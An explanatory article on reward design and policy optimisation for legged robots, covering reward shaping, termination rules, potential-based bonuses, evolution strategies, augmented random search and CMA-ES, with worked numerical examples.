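# Turning a reward function into a robot policy: black-box optimisation and reinforcement learning

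## What a reward function and a robot policy are, and why a search must connect them

A reward function is a rule that scores what a robot does at each moment. A policy is a rule that uses the robot's sensor readings to pick its next motor command. Engineers who train walking robots usually write the reward function by hand, as a short piece of code. They leave the policy to an optimiser, a program that tries many policies and shifts them towards higher scores. The two families of optimiser are black-box optimisation, which uses only the total score of each attempt, and reinforcement learning (RL), which also uses the score of each step.

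A reward function is useful because judging how a robot moved is much easier than working out the right motor commands. A neural network can learn by copying only if someone has a record of the right command for each situation, and nobody has one for the legs of a new robot. But anyone can measure how fast the robot went, whether it fell and how hard its motors worked.

### States, actions and returns

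The usual terms come from the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes this model for machines that move continuously. At each time step the robot is in a state, which includes its joint angles and speeds, the tilt and velocity of its body, and anything else that affects what happens next. The policy outputs an action, physics determines the robot's next state, and the reward function gives a number for the step. An episode lasts until a time limit or an event that ends it early, such as a fall. A rollout is one run of one policy through an episode, in simulation or on the robot.

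The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Every step counts equally when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Lee rightly treats γ as part of the objective, since changing it can change which policy is best.

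The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights form a long list of numbers, the parameters θ. One and the same θ can earn different returns, because starting poses differ, sensors are noisy, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. The quantity to maximise is therefore an average:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all the rollouts that the policy with parameters θ could produce. The optimiser searches for a θ with a high J(θ).

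### A walking robot with a three-term reward

Take a legged robot that should walk forward at 1 metre per second. Its reward at each step is

exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) + 0.5 − effort

where v is its forward speed in metres per second and effort is a scaled measure of how hard the motors work. The speed term peaks at 1 when the robot moves at exactly the right speed and fades as the error grows. The 0.5 is a bonus for every step on which the robot is still up. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, a fall ends it, and the returns below are undiscounted.

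| Behaviour | Speed term | Bonus | Effort | Reward per step | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks at speed 1 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Stands still | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.498 | 1,000 | 498 |
| Lurches at speed 0.5, then falls | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.568 | 100 | 57 |

The example is simpler than a reward used in practice but has the same structure. The reward for the locomotion controller in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) combines velocity terms of the same exponential shape with penalties for behaviour that leads to a fall.

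The clumsy attempt earns more per step than standing still. Its return is lower only because the robot falls, and the robot would have to stay up for 878 steps to catch up. A robot that is halfway to walking therefore scores far worse than one that stands still. Discounting narrows this gap considerably. With γ = 0.99, the three returns become roughly 120, 50 and 36, because most of the reward the robot misses by falling comes too late to add much to its return.

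### From the network's output to the motors

The action in most current walking policies is a set of target angles for the joints, and a simple feedback controller turns the targets into torques. Williams, Ramesh and Visser (2026), in *FlowStride*, give a complete specification for a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Their policy runs 50 times a second and outputs 12 numbers, one per leg joint, each an offset from a standing pose. Between one output and the next, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller runs 1,000 times a second and computes for each joint

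torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. Williams and colleagues use a knee stiffness Kp of 150 newton-metres per radian, so a target 0.1 radian from the current angle produces 15 newton-metres of torque before damping. If the foot is on the ground and the knee cannot move freely, the joint never reaches the target, and the offset in effect sets how hard the leg pushes.

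At these rates each target stays in force for twenty physics steps, and 1,000 policy steps make 20 seconds of walking. Other systems mostly use the same design with different numbers. In *SENTINEL* (2025), which uses a G1 with 29 joints, the policy also runs at 50 hertz but the PD controller runs at 200. In *HumanoidNDM* (2026) the controller clips each torque to the hardware's limits, so the motor can deliver less torque than the policy's target would otherwise produce. Lee points out that the torque available from an electric motor also typically drops as the joint turns faster. A simulator without that limit will reward motions that the real robot cannot make.

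The policy's input leaves out part of the state. In *FlowStride*, the network receives the last five readings of 45 numbers: the pelvis's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the joint angles and speeds, and the previous action. Forward speed is missing because the robot cannot measure it directly, but the example's reward scores forward speed. In a simulator, the program can look up v whenever it computes a reward. On hardware, the speed has to be measured separately. In *Open-DiffLoco*, Opat (2026) tracked a real four-legged robot with external cameras to measure its speed.

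### Why J has no simple derivative

If J were a smooth formula in θ, an optimiser could compute its gradient and follow it uphill, which is how most neural networks learn. In the course slides *Policy Search*, Peng explains that this is difficult because the reward function, the dynamics or both may not be differentiable.

For legged robots, the difficulty in the dynamics comes mostly from contact. A foot can be off the ground, stuck to it or sliding along it, and the equations of motion differ between these three modes. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain in *DiffContact* that an exact derivative describes how the motion would change if every foot stayed in its present mode. It treats a foot stuck to the floor as permanently stuck, so it cannot show that lifting the foot might help. Kim and colleagues used this exact derivative to train policies on two tasks that did not prescribe a gait,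 with ten random seeds per task. In nearly all rollouts, the robot pitched forward and fell because its feet did not keep up with its body.

Longer trajectories make this worse, because an early action affects a late reward through every step between them, and the derivative multiplies one matrix per step. Over hundreds of steps, this product tends to explode or vanish. Kim and colleagues differentiated through only 20 policy steps at a time, or half a second of motion.

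A physical robot may offer no equations to differentiate, because nobody has an exact formula for the friction in a worn gearbox or the give of a carpet. Even a good simulator may not provide derivatives. Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024) worked around this in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* by running the motion in an ordinary simulator and taking the derivatives from a much simpler model, which treats the robot's body as a single rigid block.

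Reward code is also often full of thresholds. The reward for a robotic leg in *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) penalises a misplaced foot only while the knee is below a height of 0.2, and includes a ground-force term only once the robot has touched down. Opat notes that rewards for keeping a foot in the air, or for lifting certain legs together, frequently use step functions too. A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. The walking example's test for a fall is also a threshold. The 0.5 bonus is constant while the robot stays up, so its derivative is zero and it adds nothing to a slope computed along that rollout, even if the robot is about to fall.

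Researchers have found ways past these obstacles. Kim and colleagues kept the hard contact in the simulation and smoothed it only when computing derivatives. Their policy learned to trot in about 100,000 simulated steps, compared with roughly 10 million for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common RL algorithm for legged robots. Training took 108 seconds on a desktop computer, and the policy ran on a 45-kilogram quadruped without further adjustment. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, averaged derivatives over many slightly shifted versions of each hard contact and transferred the resulting policies to a real G1, to their knowledge the first such transfer to a humanoid. Contact therefore no longer rules out using derivatives, but someone still has to alter the derivatives, the contact model or the reward before the derivatives are of much use. Fewer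 steps also may not mean less training time. Opat's derivative-based training needed about a hundredth of PPO's steps but was still slower than the best PPO software.

### Why J can still be sampled

We can still estimate J by running the policy many times and averaging the total reward per rollout, even if the simulator and the reward code are not smooth. Suppose a policy walks for the whole episode in nine rollouts out of ten, earning 1,200 each time, and in the tenth falls after 100 steps, earning 120. Its J is 0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 120 = 1,092. An average over 100 rollouts will typically land within about 30 points of that.

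Averaging also smooths some of the jaggedness. A small change in θ can change a single rollout's score from 1,200 to 120, but across many randomly varied rollouts the share that ends in a fall shifts gradually. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the mathematical version in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*. If a function f(x) is replaced by its average over small Gaussian shifts of x, the result is smooth even where f is not. The slope of this smoothed function is also an average, and it can be estimated from values of f alone. These estimates are noisy, and the usual way to reduce the noise is to run more rollouts. The RL run that trained the walking expert in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and about 300 million steps, which is about 69 days of walking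 at 50 steps a second.

Random guessing alone would not find a good policy because, as Jordana and colleagues note, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Even the policy network of Kim and colleagues, which is small by current standards, has about 50,000 weights. The search therefore has to learn from each batch of rollouts where to look next. Sigaud and Stulp (2018) explain in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* that this search is indirect because the parameters are related to their score only through the observed behaviour.

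To learn from rollouts, an optimiser has to vary what the robot does, which it can do by adding random noise to the policy's parameters or to its actions. Black-box methods that train a policy mostly vary the parameters. They draw a shifted copy of θ, run that policy unchanged for a whole episode and attribute the total return to the shift. Reinforcement learning mostly adds noise to the motor targets at every step instead of to θ (12 numbers per step for a robot like the G1), and can then estimate which of these small deviations preceded better rewards.

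### Three gaps between the wish and the behaviour

The author of a reward function wants a certain behaviour, and three different things can go wrong on the way to it.

- The optimiser does not reach the best return that the written reward allows. This is an optimisation shortfall. If the search settles on standing still, it leaves at least 702 points of the example's return unearned.
- The reward does not express what its author meant, and the policy earns a high return without doing the task. The usual name is reward hacking. Nothing in the example's reward describes how the legs should move, so a robot that shuffled along on its knees at the right speed and the same effort would also earn 1,200, provided the fall test let it pass.
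- The simulator is not the robot. This is the sim-to-real gap. A policy can earn 1,200 in simulation and then fall over after two seconds on a real floor.

The same behaviour can come from different gaps. In the example, a motionless robot is a failure of the search, because walking earns far more reward than standing still. If the author had multiplied the effort term by four, walking would earn 0.3 a step and standing still about 0.44. The motionless robot would then earn more than the walk the author had in mind, and the fault would lie in the reward.

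## Writing a reward that an optimiser can use

A reward function determines which policy is best. It also has to let an optimiser distinguish a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one while both are still bad. These requirements often conflict, because a term that helps an untrained robot learn can also change what the trained robot does. Adding such terms is called reward shaping.

### Rewarding success or rewarding progress

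The simplest reward for the walking robot would be 1 point for covering 15 metres within the 20-second episode, and 0 otherwise. A sparse reward like this leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it doesn't help at the start of training. An untrained network falls over almost at once, so every rollout scores zero and the scores give the optimiser no basis for ranking policies.

Sparse signals can still work if some failures are better than others. In the Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a simulated rider learned to balance a bicycle from a single signal, a penalty for falling over. The rider controlled the steering torque and could lean slightly to one side. In one training run, the longest of its first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Over 40 runs, it needed an average of about 500 falls before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

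Learning was slow partly because the penalty came late. In Randløv's example, the rider turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and falls. It is hard to tell which turn caused the fall and which ones helped.

A dense reward gives a score at every step, which shortens the delay between an action and its reward and lets the designer use a smaller discount factor, γ. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that γ = 0.97 helped with following a commanded speed, while 0.99 worked better for imitating human movements such as dancing. At 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one, so the next few dozen steps have to contain most of the useful information.

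The drawback is that each dense term is a guess about how the robot should do the task. The walking example scores speed at every moment, so a robot that slows down to step over a cable loses reward for doing something sensible.

### Weights and widths

A weight in a reward function means little without the typical size of the quantity it multiplies. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with a reward that gives weight 10 to matching the commanded velocity and 0.0001 to the penalty on squared torque. If ten leg joints each apply 30 newton-metres, their squared torques add up to 9,000, so the penalty subtracts 0.9 from the reward at each step.

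The weights also determine how much of one term is worth giving up for another. In the walking example, speeding up from 0.9 to 1.0 metres per second adds 0.039 to the reward. If the extra effort subtracts more than that, the best policy walks slightly too slowly.

The width of the speed term matters as well. The example divides the squared speed error by 0.25. Dividing it by 1 instead would make the reward fade more gradually:

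| Change in speed | Gain with width 0.25 | Gain with width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| From 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

The wider term helps a robot that has barely started to move, but a competent walker gains less by matching the exact speed. It also raises the speed reward for standing still from 0.018 to 0.368, which makes the search more likely to settle on standing still.

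Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Many RL algorithms still train differently, because the size of the rewards affects the size of their updates.

### Ending the episode and rewarding survival

Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. This would rule out the knee-shuffling robot in the walking example. Jeon and colleagues end an episode, with a penalty of 100, if the body tilts by roughly 45 degrees, moves or spins too fast, or collides with itself.

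Ending the episode when the robot falls avoids simulating steps in which it is lying on the floor. It also means the robot loses the reward it could have earned in later steps. In Jeon and colleagues' set-up, this loss can be much larger than the explicit 100-point penalty. Perfect tracking earns 15 points per step before other terms, so the penalty equals less than seven steps of perfect tracking, whereas the discounted future reward can approach 1,500 points.

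When a termination rule ends an episode, the policy gets no practice at what would have come next. A robot whose episodes always end at a fall does not learn to get up. A rule that is too strict can also cut off clumsy attempts that would have led to progress.

A fall lowers the total reward only if the reward still to come is positive. Without the 0.5 bonus in the walking example, an early policy that thrashes its legs without moving forward, at an effort of 0.30, would score −0.282 per step. Thrashing for the full 1,000 steps would score −282, and falling after 20 steps would score about −6, so the optimiser would favour policies that fall over quickly. With the bonus, the same two rollouts score 218 and 4, so staying up is better.

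A bonus that is too large makes walking much less worth the risk of falling, and robots fall a lot while they learn to walk. If the bonus were 5 instead of 0.5, standing still would earn 4,998 and a full walk 5,700. A robot that walks well but falls at step 800 would earn 4,560, which is less than it would get for standing still. Under the original reward, the same robot earns 960, almost twice the 498 for standing still. Walking is still the best policy with either bonus.

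### Penalties on effort and jerky action

A simulated motor can reverse direction at every control step without wearing out, so designers usually penalise effort, measured by torque or energy, and the action rate, the change from one motor command to the next. Jeon and colleagues also penalise sudden changes in the action rate.

These penalties make the motion smoother, but the easiest way to avoid them is to do nothing. They can also discourage the quick step that keeps a robot from falling after a push.

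The action-rate penalty can also discourage exploration in RL, which explores by adding noise to the commands. With Jeon and colleagues' weight and control rate, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radian on each of ten joints would reduce the reward by about 2 points per step, even if the underlying motion were smooth. An optimiser can recover those points by reducing the noise, but it then explores less.

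One remedy is to phase in the penalties. Seo and colleagues increase the weights on all their penalties as episodes get longer, which happens as the robot gets better at staying up, and they report that this makes exploration considerably simpler. In the walking example, thrashing on the spot and standing still both earn 0.518 per step when there is no effort penalty, so the reward doesn't favour standing still. At full weight, thrashing earns 0.218 and standing still earns 0.498, but by then the robot should already be walking.

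The drawback is that the objective changes during training. The total reward can drop while the policy improves, so progress has to be tracked with a measure that stays fixed. For locomotion, Seo and colleagues plot only the reward for matching the commanded linear velocity. A gait learned under light penalties may also be a poor starting point for the final reward, and the optimiser is not guaranteed to move away from it.

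### When a hard limit works better

A policy will incur a penalty if it gains more reward elsewhere by doing so. Jeon and colleagues penalise joint angles beyond 90% of the joint's limit, with a weight of 10. Going 0.1 radian past that point subtracts 1 point per step, so the total reward still rises if velocity tracking improves by more than 1 point. This trade-off is acceptable for mild wear, but bad for anything that could break the robot.

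A hard constraint is better when no amount of reward would justify a violation and the designer can enforce the limit directly. It also leaves one fewer weight to tune. Seo and colleagues bounded each joint's command by the distance from its default position to its mechanical limit, and found that this reduced the tuning their algorithms needed.

Hard limits can distort behaviour too. Under PD control, a bound on the target angle limits how hard the joint can push. With a stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian and a bound of 0.4 radian, a joint at its default angle can produce at most 60 newton-metres. Seo and colleagues recommend removing the bounds if the robot cannot generate enough torque. They also found that training was stable without the bounds once they had tuned everything else.

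Clipping works for commands because the controller sets them. It cannot directly limit how hard a foot hits the floor, which depends on the physics of many earlier time steps. Designers mostly use penalties and termination for such quantities.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved from balancing a simulated bicycle to the harder task of also riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, which made this behaviour easy to learn.

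Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe another cause of the same behaviour. If the rider earns a bonus for balancing, the accumulated bonus can exceed the reward for reaching the goal. Circling can then be the best policy if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

A naive progress bonus can reward a bicycle for riding in circles. For example, a bicycle starts 10 units from its goal and earns 1 point for each step that brings it closer, plus 20 points on arrival. It can ride straight there in 10 steps, or it can ride a four-step loop on which its distance goes from 10 to 9, 8, 9 and back to 10. Each lap earns 2 points, and the bicycle can keep lapping until the episode ends.

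The alternative bonus uses a potential, a function Φ(s) that gives every state a number. Here Φ is minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the four steps of the loop earn +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a lap earns nothing. The table gives discounted returns for γ = 0.99, with 1,000 steps of circling:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
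|---|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Rides in circles | 0 | 50.5 | 10.0 |

Under the naive bonus, circling earns almost twice as much reward as arriving. The potential-based bonus adds 10 to both rows, so the gap between them doesn't change.

### Why the potential-based bonus leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for any potential. A textbook from the University of Queensland sets out the shaped return, which adds the bonus to the reward at each step. Written out, it begins

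[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second bracket, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. The same happens at every later step, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, what remains is

original return − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

The last term vanishes if the episode never ends, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If an episode can end, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state. In both cases, the return of every policy that starts from s₀ shifts by exactly −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to describe all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

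Because Φ is set to zero at the end, a bicycle that falls over 10 units from the goal receives +10 at that moment, as its potential jumps from −10 to 0. This does not make falling a good policy, since every other policy from the same start also gains 10 in total. But a learner may not have learned this after only a few rollouts.

The theorem's main limit is that it guarantees the optimal policy stays the same, but not that a finite training run will find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why for several algorithms that learn Q-values, which are predictions of the return after taking a given action in a given state. Adding the potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as starting the learner with Q-values based on the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess. A good guess saves time, but a bad one can leave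 the learner with a poor policy when training stops. The theorem also doesn't fix a flawed reward, since it preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer wrote.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on their humanoid. They trained ten policies with each of three rewards: a basic one, one that added direct rewards for good posture, and one that added the same posture terms as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only marginally. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because training was much less sensitive to their scale. This fits the derivation, since scaling up a direct posture reward makes posture more important than running, while scaling up a potential only makes the constant shift larger.

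Their version lost the exact guarantee, however, because discounting inside the bonus made learning unstable, so they used γ = 1 there and kept γ = 0.99 for the returns. This adds a direct reward of 1% of Φ at each step on top of the usual shift. The best policy can therefore change slightly, but the posture terms have much less influence than they would as ordinary rewards.

### A humanoid reward with fewer than ten terms

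Rewards for humanoid walking have often had 20 or more terms, many of which prescribe details of posture and foot placement. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, and added a term only if they found it necessary. Their walking reward contains the following parts:

| Part of the reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded forward and sideways speed | Drives the walking, together with the turning term |
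| Match the commanded turning speed | Makes the robot steer |
| Match a target foot height | Guides the leg as it swings |
| Penalty for leaving the default pose | Avoids extreme joint angles |
| Penalties on the feet | Keep the feet parallel and stop them crossing |
| Reward for each step without a fall | Encourages the robot to stay up |
| Penalties on torso tilt | Keep the torso close to upright |
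| Penalty on the action rate | Smooths the motor commands |

Nearly the same short reward worked on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and with three RL algorithms. This is good evidence that robust walking does not require a long list of reward terms. It is weaker evidence about what each missing term would have contributed, because the published learning curves compare algorithms and training settings under the short reward.

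The reward is also short partly because other parts of the training shape the robot's behaviour. The termination rule discourages crawling. Symmetry augmentation, which adds mirror-image copies of the robot's experience, encourages an even gait without a reward term for it. Random pushes favour gaits that can recover. The robot also receives a command to stand still 20% of the time, so it learns to stand as well as walk. Copying only the eight rows of the table, without these other parts, might produce a noticeably worse walk.

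### Scores for a whole episode

Some measures an engineer cares about describe a whole rollout, such as energy used per metre, peak torque, or a person's rating of the gait out of ten. Black-box search can use any of these directly as its score.

Such scores are awkward for step-based RL. The obvious approach is to give zero reward at every step except the last, which gets the whole score. The algorithm then has to work out which of 1,000 actions, each with 12 motor targets, deserve the credit. Discounting makes this harder because, with γ = 0.99, a score that arrives at step 1,000 counts for about 0.004% of its full value when discounted back to the first step. The final score may also depend on something the current state does not show, such as the highest torque so far.

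Designers can sometimes convert an episode score into step rewards. To penalise the highest torque in an episode, for example, they can add the highest torque so far to the state and, whenever the robot exceeds it, subtract the increase from the reward. These penalties add up to the episode's maximum torque. A person's rating of the gait is harder to split into step rewards.

When success is so rare that every candidate policy scores zero, black-box search has nothing to guide it, so it needs partial credit too. Potential-based shaping cannot provide this, because the search uses only total rewards, and when all rollouts start in the same state, the shaping bonus adds the same constant to every total. One of the gradient estimates that Jordana and colleagues describe subtracts the unperturbed policy's score from each candidate's, which removes the constant. Partial credit for a black-box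 method has to change the differences between totals, for example by counting the metres covered before a fall. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem does not guarantee that this kind of change preserves the optimal policy.

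## Black-box search over policy parameters and action sequences

Black-box search treats a rollout as a function F(θ) that maps policy parameters to a return. The simplest method that improves on blind guessing is greedy local search, which adds random noise to θ, runs the resulting policy, and keeps the new parameters if they score higher. Jordana and colleagues note that greedy search can converge to the best solution under some regularity conditions, although the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Because it keeps every apparent improvement, greedy search also accumulates policies that scored well by luck, since a policy that falls in one rollout out of ten looks perfect in the other nine.

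Greedy search ignores how much better or worse each trial was. Finite differences uses this information to estimate a gradient. It nudges one parameter, reruns the policy, divides the change in return by the size of the nudge, and repeats this for every parameter. With n parameters this takes n + 1 rollouts, so one update to a network with 50,000 weights needs 50,001 rollouts, or more than 11 days of walking at 20 seconds per rollout.

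Nudging all n parameters at once in a random direction takes fewer rollouts than nudging them one at a time, since two rollouts give the slope along that direction. For convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one, this search needs at most about n times as many updates as exact gradient descent. Each update takes roughly n times fewer rollouts than a full set of finite differences, so even in the worst case the total number of rollouts is about the same. This result is encouraging, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a walking robot, whose return is not convex.

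### The gradient of a smoothed return

An evolution strategy (ES) replaces F with its average over random perturbations:

F_σ(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

Here ε is a vector with one standard normal random number per parameter, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. F_σ is smooth even where F jumps, but for a large σ its best point can differ from F's.

To find the gradient, write z = θ + σε for the perturbed parameters. The average becomes an integral over z:

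F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z; θ) dz, where p(z; θ) is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|² / 2σ²)

Now θ appears only in the bell curve p, so there is no need to differentiate F. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p times (z − θ)/σ², which equals p times ε/σ. Substituting this gives

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]

The gradient is an average of perturbations, each multiplied by its score. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this formula to train neural network policies.

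Used directly, the formula is very noisy. If every return is near 1,000, the estimate multiplies every perturbation by about 1,000, and the small differences between the returns are hard to detect. A paired perturbation removes the shared part. The optimiser runs both θ + σε and θ − σε, and computes

g = [ F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε) ] / 2σ × ε

For example, take F = −(θ₁ − 3)² − (θ₂ − 1)², which has its peak at (3, 1). The search starts at (0, 0), where F = −10, with σ = 0.5. Two pairs give:

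| Direction ε | Score at θ + σε | Score at θ − σε | Difference / 2σ | Estimate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −6.5 | −14.5 | 8 | (8, 8) |
| (1, −1) | −8.5 | −12.5 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The mean of the two estimates is (6, 2), which equals the true gradient. A step of 0.1 times this gradient moves θ to (0.6, 0.2) and raises F from −10 to −6.4.

Two pairs are enough here because there are only two parameters and the directions are at right angles. With n parameters and N random pairs, the typical error in the gradient estimate is about √(n/N) times the length of the gradient, even if the returns contain no noise. For 50,000 weights and 1,000 pairs, the error is about seven times as long as the gradient. The search still makes progress because the errors point in different directions at each update and partly cancel over many small steps.

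The search is also easier than the number of weights would suggest, because errors in directions that barely change the robot's behaviour do little harm. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters, but ES solves the problem the same way once the noise and step size are rescaled. On Atari games, they got slightly better results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

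### Ranks, seeds and perturbations that change behaviour

The whole algorithm is short:

1. Draw N random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N.
2. Run one episode with θ + σεᵢ and one with θ − σεᵢ for each perturbation.
3. Replace the 2N returns with scores based on their ranks.
4. Average the paired estimates and move θ a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat from the new θ.

Ranking stops one extreme return from dominating the update. Returns of 1,200, 498, 120 and 57 might become scores of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking also made ES less likely to settle into a poor local optimum early in training. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ranks, so the designer doesn't have to worry about the reward's scale.

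However, ranks can change what the search optimises. Suppose one policy earns 1,200 in nine rollouts out of ten and 120 in the tenth, while another earns 1,150 every time. The steady policy has the higher average, 1,150 against 1,092, but the risky one gets the better rank nine times out of ten. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) object that ranking makes it hard to tell what objective ES is optimising.

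Shared random seeds make ES easy to run on many computers at once. Workers know each other's seeds and can reconstruct each other's perturbations, so they only have to send their returns. Sharing gradients for a network with 50,000 weights would require sending 50,000 numbers. Salimans and colleagues found that training speed rose in proportion to the number of processor cores, up to 1,440. This speed matters because ES can need considerably more simulated experience than RL.

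The perturbations are useful only if they change what the policy does. On some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues fixed this in most games by normalising the signals inside the network. For simulated hopping and swimming robots, they rounded each action to one of ten values, so that a small change in the weights could cause a visible change in movement.

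Each perturbation stays fixed for a whole episode, so making decisions more often does not add random choices to the estimate. Salimans and colleagues used ES to train policies for Pong with a decision every one, two, three or four frames, and the learning curves were very similar.

Perturbing a very large network takes a lot of memory, because each perturbation is as big as the network. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the memory needed by multiplying two thin matrices to make the perturbation for each weight matrix. In the thinnest case, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. Each perturbation can change the layer only in a restricted way, but the average of many is much less restricted. The method can train networks with billions of parameters.

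### Augmented random search

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve the standard simulated walking tasks. Their augmented random search (ARS) trains a linear policy, which multiplies the sensor readings by a matrix M to get the action. For a robot with 225 inputs and 12 joint targets, as in *FlowStride*, M would have 2,700 entries.

ARS starts from M = 0 and uses the same paired perturbations as ES, with three additions.

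- It divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns it has just collected. A good walker can fall after a small change in M, so returns vary more as training goes on. Without this division, the steps in one humanoid run would have been a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start.
- It normalises each sensor reading by its mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a reading between 90 and 100 would affect the action far more than one between −1 and 1 for the same change in M.
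- It ranks each pair by the better of its two returns and discards the worst pairs. If both members of a pair do badly, their difference says little about how to improve.

The table gives the average number of episodes that each version needed to reach a set return, over three seeds:

| Simulated robot | Scaled updates only | With normalised readings | With the worst pairs also discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
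| Hopper | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 |
| Two-legged walker | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 |
| Humanoid | not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 |

Mania and colleagues tuned each version on the same three seeds, so the absolute numbers somewhat overstate performance. The differences between versions are still large, and normalising the readings seems to matter most for the hopper and the humanoid. The results also show that these simulated robots do not need a neural network to walk.

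The standard humanoid task gives a bonus of 5 points per step for staying up, so a policy that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. With bonuses like this, ARS found policies that stood still for the entire episode. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it when they evaluated the policies. They suggest that the bonus suits RL better because random actions keep an RL policy moving. In the walking example, removing the bonus could make training worse because it favours policies that fall over quickly.

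### Learning the shape of the search

ES and ARS perturb every parameter by the same typical amount and independently of the others. This is wasteful if, say, a longer stride requires two parameters to increase together. Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* how covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) learns such relationships. CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The matrix C has a row and a column for every parameter and determines how widely the search spreads in each direction.

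After running the candidates, CMA-ES ranks them and moves m to a weighted average of the better ones, typically the top half. It then updates C using the successful steps yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ, measured from the old mean:

C ← (1 − c) C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ

The weights wᵢ are larger for better candidates, and c is a learning rate. Suppose C starts as the identity matrix, c is 0.2, and the only selected step is (2, 2). The new C has 1.6 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The variance is now 2.4 in the direction that raises both parameters and 0.8 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Later candidates are therefore more likely to raise both parameters or lower both.

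The product yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, so this update loses the sign of each step. CMA-ES recovers it by keeping a running sum of the recent moves of m, which Hansen calls an evolution path. If the moves keep pointing the same way, the path grows long, and CMA-ES stretches C in that direction and increases σ. If they cancel out, the path stays short and CMA-ES reduces σ.

A full covariance matrix C is too large for big networks. With n = 50,000 weights, C has 2.5 billion entries, which take 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the work of factorising it to draw samples grows as n³. C is also slow to learn, because Hansen's recommended learning rate of about 2/n² for the evolution-path update averages over roughly n²/2 generations. That is 450 generations for 30 parameters and 1.25 billion for 50,000. Larger populations and consistent evolution paths can speed this up a lot, but a full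 matrix is still impractical at this size.

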